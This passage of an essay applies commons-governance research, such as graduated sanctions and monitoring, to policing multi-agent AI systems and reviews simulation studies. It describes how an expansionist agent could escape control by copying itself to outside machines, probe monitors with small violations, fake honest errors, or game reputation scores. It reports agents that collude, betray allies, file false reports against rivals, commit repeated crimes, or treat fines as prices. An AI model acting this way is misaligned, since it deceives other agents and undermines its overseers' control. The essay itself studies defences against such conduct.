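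Patrolmen also used judgement. One of them found thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles before the permitted date. They needed the poles at once to hold up their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school.

Forgiveness matters more when monitors make mistakes. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, contrast graduated sanctions with a strategy from game theory called *grim trigger*, in which everyone stops cooperating for good after a single violation. If ten farmers each take 25 turns a year and their neighbours wrongly report 1% of those turns as violations, the chance of a year without a false report is only about 8%. Under grim trigger, cooperation would probably collapse within the year even if nobody cheated, whereas under graduated sanctions the first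 false report would lead only to a small fine for one farmer.

### How much watching is enough

Li and colleagues express the link between watching and punishing as an inequality. If γ is the probability of detection, *S* the penalty, *T* the payoff from cheating and *R* the payoff from obeying, then obeying is the better choice when

γ*S* > *T* − *R*.

This *inspection condition* adapts the earlier threshold for punishing expansion to an offender who keeps the gain and receives a separate penalty. If cheating brings in $100 more than obeying, the penalty must exceed $200 when people notice half of all violations and $2,000 when they notice one in twenty. Castellón's fines alone would have failed this test when a crop was at stake, so *S* must also have included the loss of reputation and the prospect of harsher punishment later.

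The inequality treats the chance of detection as fixed, but it depends on how often watchers choose to watch. Franz Weissing and Ostrom modelled this as a game between a farmer who might steal water and the next in line, who might keep watch. Watching isn't worth the effort when theft is rare, but farmers gain by stealing if nobody watches, so the usual result is some theft and some watching.

In a simple version, a watcher always catches a thief, watching costs *c*, and a catch is worth *r* to the watcher. Watching breaks even when farmers steal in *c*/*r* of turns, so theft settles at that rate. If a catch is worth $10, farmers steal 20% of the time when watching costs $2 and 1% of the time when it costs 10 cents.

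In a model with a watcher and a potential thief, the rate of theft depends on the watcher's cost of checking divided by the reward for catching a thief (*c*/*r*), not on the fine. If the fine rises, the watcher checks less often and theft returns to its old level. A heavier fine reduces theft only if the watcher gets part of the money, as in Castellón, where the accuser received a third of each fine. For AI agents, this suggests that making expansion easier to detect may do more good than raising penalties that are already severe.

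### Where self-government failed

Ostrom drew her eight principles from the long-lived communities, so those communities were bound to fit them. The failed communities are a better test, and none of them satisfied more than three of the principles.

At Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, the government encouraged some fishers to buy large trawlers in the 1970s and rarely enforced the rule requiring trawlers to stay three miles from shore. Small-boat owners were angry but could do nothing about it. More boats arrived until the fleet as a whole was losing money.

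In California's Mojave region, landowners pumping groundwater had elections, courts and the freedom to organise. But they could not agree whether the region's fifteen underground basins should count as one, or whether small users should have the same rights as large ones. They suspended their lawsuit in 1974 without limiting anyone's pumping.

The fishing village of Mawelle in Sri Lanka had a fair system for taking turns with large nets, and people kept to it. The beach could support 20 to 30 nets, but the fishers could not enforce a limit on new ones. As more people joined the rotation, each had fewer turns at the best times, and profits fell.

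Two decades later, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies relevant to the principles. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73. The nine that argued mainly from theory averaged only 2.33, so most of the criticism was abstract.

The reviewers also coded 77 individual cases. A case counted in favour of a principle if a community had followed it and succeeded, or had lacked it and failed. Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it, although the evidence for nested layers was statistically weaker than the rest. These correlations don't prove that the principles caused the success. A community that gets on well may find it easier both to look after a pasture and to set up a court. The coding also relied on each author's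 account of whether the community had succeeded, and an author who believed in the principles may have looked harder for them in the successes.

### Names, copies and memory

Several recent proposals apply Ostrom's principles to AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies them to people who share data, computing power or models. In two other proposals, the rules apply to AI agents. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) considers companies that employ AI agents alongside people, and *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) presents rules for agents that write and vote on entries in a shared knowledge base.

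In Harré's worked example, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting always saves a player one year in prison. An institution counts each player's defections and adds a penalty that grows by a fixed step each time. If the step is 0.3 years, the first three penalties are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 years, so a player still gains by defecting. The fourth penalty is 1.2 years, which is more than the year saved. An agent that came back under a new name after each defection would never reach the fourth penalty, because it would receive the first one every time.

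Johnson's answer is to give new names little trust. A newcomer's votes carry the minimum weight, and its contributions go into a separate queue for closer checking until it has built a record. This slows down an agent that changes its name, but a patient one could build records for a hundred names at once.

The Japanese villages solved this more simply by giving rights to the common land to households. A household could not split in two without the village's permission, so a family gained no extra share by having more members. An equivalent rule for AI would give each owner one allowance of computing power, however many copies the owner runs. Without such a rule, copies would crowd out other users, as the new nets did at Mawelle, even if every copy waited its turn.

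Penalties can also fall on an agent's owner. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted faulty code to the Linux operating system, which volunteers and companies maintain together. Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, describe how in 2021 Linux's leaders banned everyone with a university email address and decided to remove the university's earlier contributions. Such a ban gives an organisation a strong reason to control its members, but it also punishes people who did nothing wrong and is useless against an agent that has escaped its owner's control.

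Many agents keep no memory from one task to the next, so a warning may not change what they do later. Johnson therefore separates *deterrence*, which works on agents that remember and on owners who pay attention, from *containment*, which works on the rest. The protocol's penalties start with a warning, then escalate to slower access, suspended privileges and finally a ban. The system enforces these restrictions itself, whether or not the agent knows about them. If the owner responds, one fine can have a wider effect on an AI system than on a village, because a developer that corrects the model corrects every copy.

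Johnson also tries to spare agents that make honest mistakes. An agent that makes random errors goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less but its record of offences doesn't grow. An agent whose errors are all in one direction moves up the scale of penalties. An expansionist agent might fake random errors to get the milder treatment, although Johnson limits how long quarantine can last. How well any of this works is unknown, because Johnson's simulation of 100 agents tested the voting rules but never triggered the sanctions.

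### Watching agents that move fast

The monitoring principle carries over best. Data centres already record who uses which machine so that they can bill for it, much as Törbel's herders counted cows to share out cheese. Agents could also take turns on a processor, so that the next in line notices when one overruns. But if the next in line is a copy with the same goal, it may not complain. Turn-taking also can't expose an agent running on a server that its owner has forgotten, because no one is waiting to use it.

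Speed is a harder problem. Valencia's court meets once a week, and an agent that took one extra server a minute could take about 10,000 between hearings. Harré notes that AI systems can adapt within milliseconds, while people take days or weeks and institutions take months or years. He counts stock exchange circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too violently, as graduated sanctions. But they stop the innocent along with the guilty, so they are closer to a safety measure than a penalty. This lets an exchange act before anyone has decided who is to blame. Johnson's protocol similarly hides dangerous content after a quick check and holds the full review later.

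Rules that work for people may not work for agents, which can be very good at finding loopholes. In an example from Harré, Amazon's scheduling software gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart without breaking any company policy.

Collective choice and freedom to organise are riskier still to extend to AI agents. In Törbel every citizen could vote on the village rules, but if every AI agent had a vote, whoever ran the most copies would decide the rules. Villages also benefited when governments didn't interfere, but people have good reason to interfere with rules that AI agents make among themselves, since the agents might be organising against humans.

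Ostrom's principles also assume that the group can carry out its worst threat. Banishment frightens a family that can't live without the village's pasture. An agent that owns its data centres can ignore the threat, and users who depend on its services may themselves fear losing access. The fishers at Bodrum were similarly weak, since they had no power over the trawlers and the government that did wouldn't use it. Nested layers could help, because a cloud company, an electricity supplier and a government can each cut off an agent that its fellow users cannot control, if at least one of them is willing.

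### When one violation is enough

Harré expects AI agents that plan ahead to avoid even lightly punished violations, because each one increases the penalty for the next. The worked example doesn't support this. With a step of 0.3 years, an agent that plans ahead does best by defecting three times and then stopping, which saves it 1.2 years in total. If some violations benefit the agent more than others, it should save its lightly punished early offences for the most valuable ones.

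Neighbours can be lenient with a farmer who steals water only to save a dying crop, because they will have other chances to stop him. An expansionist agent's most valuable violation might be the one that puts it beyond their control, for example by copying itself to machines that nobody else controls. The heavier penalties for later offences would then never apply.

Small penalties also let an expansionist agent explore at little risk. An honest farmer learns from a small fine that the neighbours are watching, but an expansionist agent also learns which violations they notice, and can test others while risking only another small fine.

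One of the Japanese cases shows what a community can do when a single violation would be too harmful. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, farmers were desperate to break the dikes and let water into their own fields, and the guards were as tempted as everyone else. All the men patrolled the dikes together every night and watched one another until the emergency was over, instead of relying on punishment after a breach.

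Software can do the same for AI agents by blocking a forbidden action before it takes effect. Abdullah X (2026) finds in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* that software can block attempted actions if it checks a record of permissions that the agents cannot alter.

Blocking won't stop an action that nobody thought to forbid, so people still need a safe response to a first violation. One option is to pause every copy of the agent at once and decide afterwards whether to restart it. Losing a few hours is a small penalty for a bounded agent that made a mistake, but the pause denies an expansionist agent the chance to use what it has just taken. The penalty can still be graduated by making the pause longer, though even the shortest pause stops the agent completely.

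False alarms limit how widely a company can use instant pauses. If monitors wrongly flag one agent in 1,000 every hour, a company with 5,000 agents will have 120 false alarms a day, and its managers will soon switch the system off. It makes more sense to reserve instant pauses for a few actions that a bounded agent hardly ever needs, such as copying itself to an outside machine or changing its own permissions. For an agent that overruns its turn on a processor by a minute, a penalty of a few pennies is probably about right.

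## Whether AI agents will pay to police one another

Someone has to notice when an agent overruns its turn and fine it a few pennies. Other AI agents could do this, since they work as fast as the offenders. Most experiments on whether they would do it use some form of the public goods game. Punishment usually costs the same as in the best-known human experiments, with an agent giving up one token to make its target lose three.

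An agent that doesn't punish may not see that punishing would help, or it may see the benefit and still prefer to keep its tokens. An explanation might be enough to change the first kind of agent's behaviour, but the second kind needs an order or compensation.

### Agents that punish on instruction

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, language-model agents shared a limited resource, and the smaller models used it up despite good intentions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that GovSim did not let agents pay to punish those who took too much.

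Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, added punishment but also told agents when to use it. Eight agents running on Llama-3-70B simulated eating out in two groups of four. Each group split its bill equally, so when an agent ordered the expensive meal, the others paid part of the cost. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies from Boyd and Richerson's model. "Moralists", for example, ordered cheaply and punished both defectors and anyone who failed to punish them, while "reluctant cooperators" ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them. After each meal, a formula made agents likely to copy others that had done better.

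The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each. In four of them, punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3 or 6, and the punishing strategies replaced the reluctant cooperators. In the other two, the model set these amounts, and the reluctant cooperators took over.

The agents always ordered the meals their strategies required, and they punished reliably too. A developer can apparently create a punisher with a sentence or two of instructions. The experiment can't show what agents would do without those instructions. It also included only one simulation for each combination of strategies and costs, so some of the takeovers may be due to chance.

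### Rewards in place of fines

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents decide whether to spend tokens on sanctioning one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens and kept any they didn't spend. Each token spent either took three from another member or gave another member one. The prompt gave the rules but no goal.

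Punishment could have left the punishers better off. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything. The other six could wipe out that gain by spending one token each on punishment. If the offender then contributed in full, each of the six would receive about 4.6 more tokens per round.

The table shows results for some of the nine models and settings, and for the people in the 2006 experiment that the game is based on.

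| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share contributing 5 or fewer | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. The last three models in the table are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and they contributed less than the other two. OpenAI's o1-mini chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. One of its agents outside that group reasoned that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". But o3-mini at medium effort always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode, so reasoning doesn't always lead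 to free-riding.

The researchers ran most models five times but o1-preview only once. They also changed the game's numbers and retold the game as a story for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and the contrast between the two models largely remained.

Rewards may be enough to keep a group of Llama agents contributing, but they are a poor way to restrain an expansionist agent. The group has to keep rewarding good behaviour, while a threat that works takes few resources after the first few rounds. A reward also gives the agent resources it could later use to expand.

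### Penalties with nobody to impose them

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let agents write their own rules. Six agents running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B played one of three games: a public goods game, a trading game or a game of gathering resources on a grid. Every ten turns, they could propose rules and adopt them by majority vote. In ten runs of each game, no agent proposed that agents should punish one another at their own expense.

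The researchers also had a model write and revise rules outside the game, keeping those that scored best. For the public goods game, this search produced a rule that everyone should contribute all ten of their tokens and spend one token on punishing a player who didn't. Groups with rules from this search averaged 0.472 on a measure with a practical ceiling of about 0.6, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.336 for groups without rules.

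In Niranjani and colleagues' data, 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties, which casts doubt on their explanation that the proposals are missing because a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members. One group, for example, decided that the system would automatically deduct any shortfall from a player who contributed too little, but nothing in the simulation made such deductions. The agents seem to have been willing to penalise one another without realising that they would have to impose the penalties themselves.

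The agents also had less help than the search, whose instructions listed the punish action and explained why agents gain from free-riding. The standard text asking agents for proposals mentioned neither. The agents had seen the action during play, but only in the public goods game, so the relevant count for punishment with tokens is zero out of ten.

Punishing was also risky in that game, because an overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds. A player that spent a token on punishment fell behind everyone except its target, so an agent trying to stay in the game had some reason to leave punishment to others.

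It is unclear how much the evolved punishment rule contributed to the higher scores, because agents with the rule spent almost nothing on punishment. The threat may have deterred them from free-riding, or they may simply have obeyed the rule to contribute ten tokens. A version of the game in which the pot shrank by a quarter instead of growing favors the second explanation. By the last ten rounds only three players were left. A player that kept its ten tokens would have gained 7.5, more than the maximum of 6 that the other two could have taken from it under the rule. Yet the scores imply that nearly everyone still contributed in full, even though contributing reduced the group's total.

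### Fines that fall on contributors

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested how closely agents match people. Teo used the ten-round game that Herrmann and colleagues had run with students, with 20 tokens a round and the usual price for punishing. The players were Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each setting had 24 groups, to match the human sample.

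Adding punishment raised people's final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens but slightly lowered the agents' contributions at every size. The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means that more generous agents were punished more.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
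| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

At three of the six model sizes, agents clearly punished high contributors more than low contributors. They were willing to pay to punish but chose the wrong targets. Revenge explains some of this behavior in people, but the agents showed almost no tendency to retaliate after being fined. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models even targeted high contributors in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. The largest model punished low contributors more, as an enforcer should, but contributions still didn't rise.

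Teo regards the choice of targets as unstable, partly because it changed with the wording. Renaming the penalty from "punishment" to "points" also cut the 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution from 10.7 tokens to 5.9. If changing one word can make that much difference, the results are a weak guide to how agents would police one another at work. The software also recorded unreadable replies as zero, so the data may understate how much the agents punished.

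All the models in these experiments are much weaker than those in use by December 2026, and more capable models could be either more or less willing to punish. Teo discusses a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end, which the Qwen models did not do. Models that look ahead like this should be better at seeing when punishing another agent would benefit them, but also when someone else is likely to do it for them.

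### Seeing the benefit and weighing the price

Some agents understand the purpose of punishment but still decline to spend tokens on it. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports the reasons agents gave. Four open models, Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, played together for ten rounds, with 30 runs planned for each main condition. The shared pot grew by 60%, and each token spent on punishment removed three from the agent being punished. The prompt set each agent's sole objective as maximising its own score.

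An agent running on Qwen identified the lowest contributor but decided that spending 10 tokens to take 30 from that player was "not optimal in this round" and preferred to save punishment for later. One running on Mixtral raised the risk of starting a cycle of retaliation. A DeepSeek agent, however, called fining a low contributor a "worthwhile investment", citing a lesson that the researchers had added to its prompt from an earlier game. These explanations may not reflect what drove the choices, but they show that at least some agents could connect punishment with later cooperation.

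The agents in this experiment spent tokens to punish one another, and their earnings suggest that they spent a lot. In one set of runs, agents contributed 48% of their tokens, which should have brought their average earnings to about 258. They finished with 184, less than the 200 each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Since each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, the shortfall from 258 implies that the average agent spent about 18 tokens on punishing others, despite orders to care only about its own score.

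Letting each agent send a one-word message beforehand raised contributions to 71%, but reported earnings fell to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents which signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Part of the fall in earnings may be an error. In a version where the pot quadrupled, agents that could send messages contributed everything, which should have earned them 800 tokens each over ten rounds. The paper reports 480, the amount they would earn in six rounds.

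Varying the price of punishment would more clearly separate unwillingness to pay from misunderstanding. If agents that refuse to punish for one token do punish when it is free, the price was stopping them. If they still don't punish, or fine the high contributors, they probably don't see how punishment would help. The experimenters could also ask each agent beforehand what it expects a fine to change.

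Even then, game tokens would be a poor substitute for real stakes. An agent in one of these games has nothing else to do with its tokens, whereas an agent working for a company has a task to finish. If it uses a tenth of its available computing power to police someone else's agent, its owner gets less work done and may replace it with one that doesn't police others.

### Alliances against the richest agent

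*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could grow stronger by taking resources from one another. In most of its 312 runs, about 25 GPT-4o agents lived in a simulated town where each needed roughly one unit of resources a day to survive. They could work in factories, give gifts or attack one another. A successful attacker took everything its victim had, and richer agents were more likely to win.

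An agent that grew rich this way would be an obvious target for a hostile coalition. But in the cases that Zhang and colleagues describe, agents formed alliances to help each other or to attack weaker agents. In one case, an agent instructed to value power invited another to join a "guaranteed attack" on a third, then attacked the agent it had invited. The researchers had GPT-5 count seven kinds of behaviour in the logs, including cooperation and betrayal, but balancing wasn't one of them.

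The rules also made balancing difficult. An attack's chance of success depended only on the difference between the attacker's own resources and the target's, so allies couldn't combine their strength in a single attack. An agent with three fewer units than its target had about a 5% chance of success, and one with ten fewer had about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Allies could have given their resources to one agent, but that agent would then have become the new threat.

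They could also have attacked separately on the same day. If 24 agents each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time. Against a target ten units richer than each of them, the chance that any would succeed falls to about 0.1%. Opposition could therefore work early, while the gap was small. But attackers lost nothing when they failed, so even a mass attack would have been weak evidence that agents will pay to oppose an expansionist.

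Agents instructed to reject power behaved most like the foragers who humbled would-be chiefs. One gave resources to an ally for the sake of equality and resolved to "remain vigilant against hierarchy". Zhang and colleagues report that such agents enforced equality strongly enough to discourage expansion, though their communities kept shrinking. The agents' dislike of hierarchy came from their prompts. The prompts also included sample messages, such as an invitation to join an attack, so even the alliances that did form may not have been entirely the agents' own idea.

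## Whether sanctions restrain AI agents

If a human or machine punishes an expansionist agent, the penalty may work by deterrence or by selection. With AI, selection takes two separate steps. The first is *removal*, in which the agent loses its access or resources, or someone shuts it down. In the second, developers make fewer copies of that type of agent and build fewer successors on it. Below, *selection* means only this second step.

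A penalty can succeed in one of these ways and fail in the others. A shutdown removes an agent even if the threat of shutdown never deterred it. But if the developer starts an identical copy an hour later, the shutdown has not selected against that kind of agent.

### Instance, model and developer

Killing an animal also ends its breeding, so removal and selection happen together. Stopping an AI agent removes it without selecting against its model, because a running agent is only one *instance* of that model. The model is a file of *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and stopping an instance doesn't change the file.

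| What the penalty hits | What it can stop | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One instance | That copy's current task | The prompt, the weights and all other copies |
| The prompt or permissions | Every copy that runs under them | The weights, which work with other prompts |
| The model | Every copy the developer controls | The training methods, and any copies elsewhere |
| The developer | Possibly the next model too | Other developers |

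*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the penalties people use against price-fixing and similar schemes, and considers how they would apply to AI agents. A platform could lower an agent's score, take away a tool or communication channel, or ban the agent temporarily or permanently. A ban works only if the platform can recognise the agent when it returns. A developer whose "Model A" is banned could change 1% of its weights and release "Model A.1" with a clean record, and there is no agreed standard for how much a model must change to count as new.

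Companies can change their names too, which is one reason to penalise the people who run them. The review describes an Australian price-fixing case in which a court fined the waste company Bingo Industries A$30 million and banned its former chief executive from managing any corporation for five years.

### Agents that treat a fine as a price

Some agents respond to the threat of a penalty, though not always in the intended direction. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models on choosing a supplier of printer toner for a company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. When the prompt included a legal requirement to use a certified supplier but mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time.

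When the researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed only 34% of the time. The certified supplier cost exactly $2,400 more, so breaking the law was cheaper on average unless an audit was certain. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini went back to obeying every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. However, five of the models obeyed every time even with the small fine.

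News of a real penalty had a much larger effect than the threat of one. In a version with softer wording and the small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed 8% of the time. When told that another company had paid a fine, it obeyed 92% of the time. But when an employee cited a deadline, none of the twelve models obeyed more than 9% of the time. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so it could easily be off by ten points, but these differences are much larger than that.

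The company would have paid the fine in this experiment, so the agents that took it into account were protecting their owner's money. Such a fine may not deter an agent that expands against its owner's wishes.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties that reduced the agents' own profits. Two agents ran rival firms that sold the same two goods. Left alone, they often divided the market so that each dominated one good, a sign of collusion. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules and in 44% of runs where the prompt forbade collusion. In a third set of runs, software monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and in the worst cases a suspension. Severe collusion occurred in 5.6% of these runs.

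This is the best evidence here that sanctions can restrain AI agents. The firms incurred 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs, so the agents mostly didn't foresee the penalties well enough to avoid them altogether. The software also told the firms every round where they stood and how to return to good standing, and this advice may explain some of the restraint. It looked for much the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have learned to avoid those signs while still keeping prices high. Their profits did fall by 16%, but the fines account for part of that drop.

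### The agent that kept offending

Penalties restrained agents much less in *CoordX World*, a simulated town where ten agents could work, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran all the agents on one Grok model because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation of this kind.

In one study, agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. In the next study, they could report from anywhere. If a report was proven, the offender lost *Influence*, a status score that also set its pay. Reports succeeded 42% of the time in the five runs where proof depended on witnesses, and 92% of the time in the five runs where every action left a signed entry in a shared record.

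Sanctioned agents rarely stopped committing crimes. The median gap before their next crime was one game hour, or one turn. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. It was prompted to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict, so it may have seen a sanction as progress.

The penalty was also too weak to deter an agent that cared only about Influence. Intimidation, the most common crime, gained the offender 80 points, and a proven report took away 210. Offenders therefore gained Influence on average unless the chance of a proven report was above 80/210, or about 38%. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so offenders would have gained on average even if every report had succeeded. The study can't show whether a heavier or likelier penalty would have stopped Anchor.

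The other nine agents may have been easier to deter. They committed 28 crimes in the runs with witnesses and 11 in the runs with signed records. But in the runs with signed records, the agents also read in their prompt that a reported crime would always be proven, and that statement may have deterred them more than the records did.

Reporting was also dangerous. Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, and 61 in the earlier study. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call this retribution, but some of these attacks would probably have happened anyway, because Anchor attacked others all the time and the agents that reported it were often its victims. In Teo's public goods game, agents showed almost no tendency to retaliate after a fine, so retribution may depend heavily on the prompt. Whatever the motive, an agent that expects to be attacked after reporting has a reason to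 leave it to others.

Anchor's case suggests that a penalty's effect depends on what it targets. Each sanction penalized the instance but left the prompt unchanged. Rewriting one profile might have prevented more crime than all 54 sanctions did, but only Anchor's owner could have rewritten it.

### Blocking the act instead

In 18 other runs, the software blocked criminal actions before they took effect. Agents attempted 341 crimes and completed none. This follows almost directly from the design and doesn't mean the agents had become more restrained, since Anchor kept trying. When the software allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching.

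Blocking also depends on who controls the software. In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town. The researchers scripted the host to cheat. It let its own agent, Anchor, commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 false reports that it filed against innocent agents of the other two organisations. No agent proposed expelling any of the host's agents. The same tricks failed when each organisation used the CoordX protocol to check every action for itself. Two of the three researchers designed that protocol, and all three designed the rule system that goes with it, so they had an interest in this result. They registered their plans in advance and published their data, but they tested only one model, in at most five runs per condition.

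*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) also found that prevention did better than punishment. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded goods for 200 rounds, and either side of a trade could take the other's goods without delivering its own. From round 51, the researchers added simple programs that always cheated in this way. The table shows the average honest agent's earnings in the first and last 50 rounds under five of the eight arrangements tested.

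| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A mediator completes the trade for both sides | 359 | 407 |
| A regulator warns, fines and then suspends | 318 | 319 |
| No enforcement | 318 | 283 |
| Victims pay to file complaints in a court | 206 | 189 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 189 | 160 |

No penalty could have deterred the cheats, because they were programmed to defect. If the regulator did help in the last rounds, it may have done so by suspending the cheats rather than by deterring them. The court and the private punishments did badly even before any cheats arrived. Ng and Shen say that agents left punishing to others, but agents that ignored the option should have earned about as much as agents with no enforcement. Either the agents wasted resources on punishment or the extra choices got in the way of trading. Each arrangement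 was run only once, so some of the gaps could also be due to chance.

The mediator worked best because neither side could cheat once both had agreed to use it. An agent that seizes servers doesn't ask for the owner's agreement, so mediation is little help against expansion by force.

### False reports against competitors

Removal works on agents that ignore penalties, but someone has to decide which agents to remove. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) left this decision to the agents in three simulations. In one, marketing agents competed for votes from simulated social media users; in another, chatbots competed to give the answers that users preferred; and in the third, fishing companies shared a lake. All the agents had rules to follow, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and could report violations.

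Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned. The researchers made some by *fine-tuning*, or further training, on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They made others by telling ordinary agents to win at all costs, and some of these prompts also suggested using reports to get rid of rivals.

At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. The fine-tuned agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations they also filed many false reports. One marketing agent reported a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few threatened competitors or asked other agents to report them. In these two simulations, good agents disappeared about as fast as bad ones.

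Removing restrained and expansionist agents at the same rate leaves the mix of agents unchanged. If a platform starts with 50 of each and removes 40 of each, half of the survivors are still expansionist. If it removes 40 expansionist agents and only 20 restrained ones, the expansionist share falls to a quarter.

In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. A marketing agent gains votes when any rival disappears, honest or not, but a fishing company gains most by getting rid of whoever is overfishing the lake. This supports the penalty argument, because it suggests that even misaligned agents will help to identify an expansionist that threatens resources they need. However, agents told to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery too, and the simulation collapsed within three rounds because most of the companies were gone.

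Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make reporting harder to abuse. The simplest was to have a small AI model check each report, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another without penalty. Next they removed any agent whose report failed. This stopped persistent liars but also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

Their other two methods gave each agent a reliability score. If *v* of its reports have proved valid and *f* have proved false, the score is

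(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total against the target, and the model checks the target only when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with a record of false reports needs further reports to trigger one.

An agent could still get away with lying by mixing true reports with false ones. With equal numbers of each, its score would never fall below one half. The last method prevents this by making each false report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, the scores change as follows for an agent that has filed no valid reports:

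| False reports | Basic score | Valid reports needed to return to 2/3 | Escalating score | Valid reports needed to return to 2/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

These are graduated sanctions that penalize false accusers with a loss of credibility. The next table shows how well each method separated rule-breakers from compliant agents when the misaligned agents were fine-tuned. A value of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher values are better.

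| Method | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Basic reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reliability score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of misaligned agent. But when the prompt openly told chatbots to misuse reports, removing false reporters worked better, scoring 6.83 against 1.83 for the escalating score, because agents that lie constantly are soon removed.

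An expansionist agent could file accurate reports for months, then lie about its most important rival. Its good score would only get the rival checked, so the lie would also have to fool the checking model. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that deliberately attack the checker. They also measured only which agents were removed, so their results don't show whether the survivors behaved better.

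### A rejected cheat can still spread

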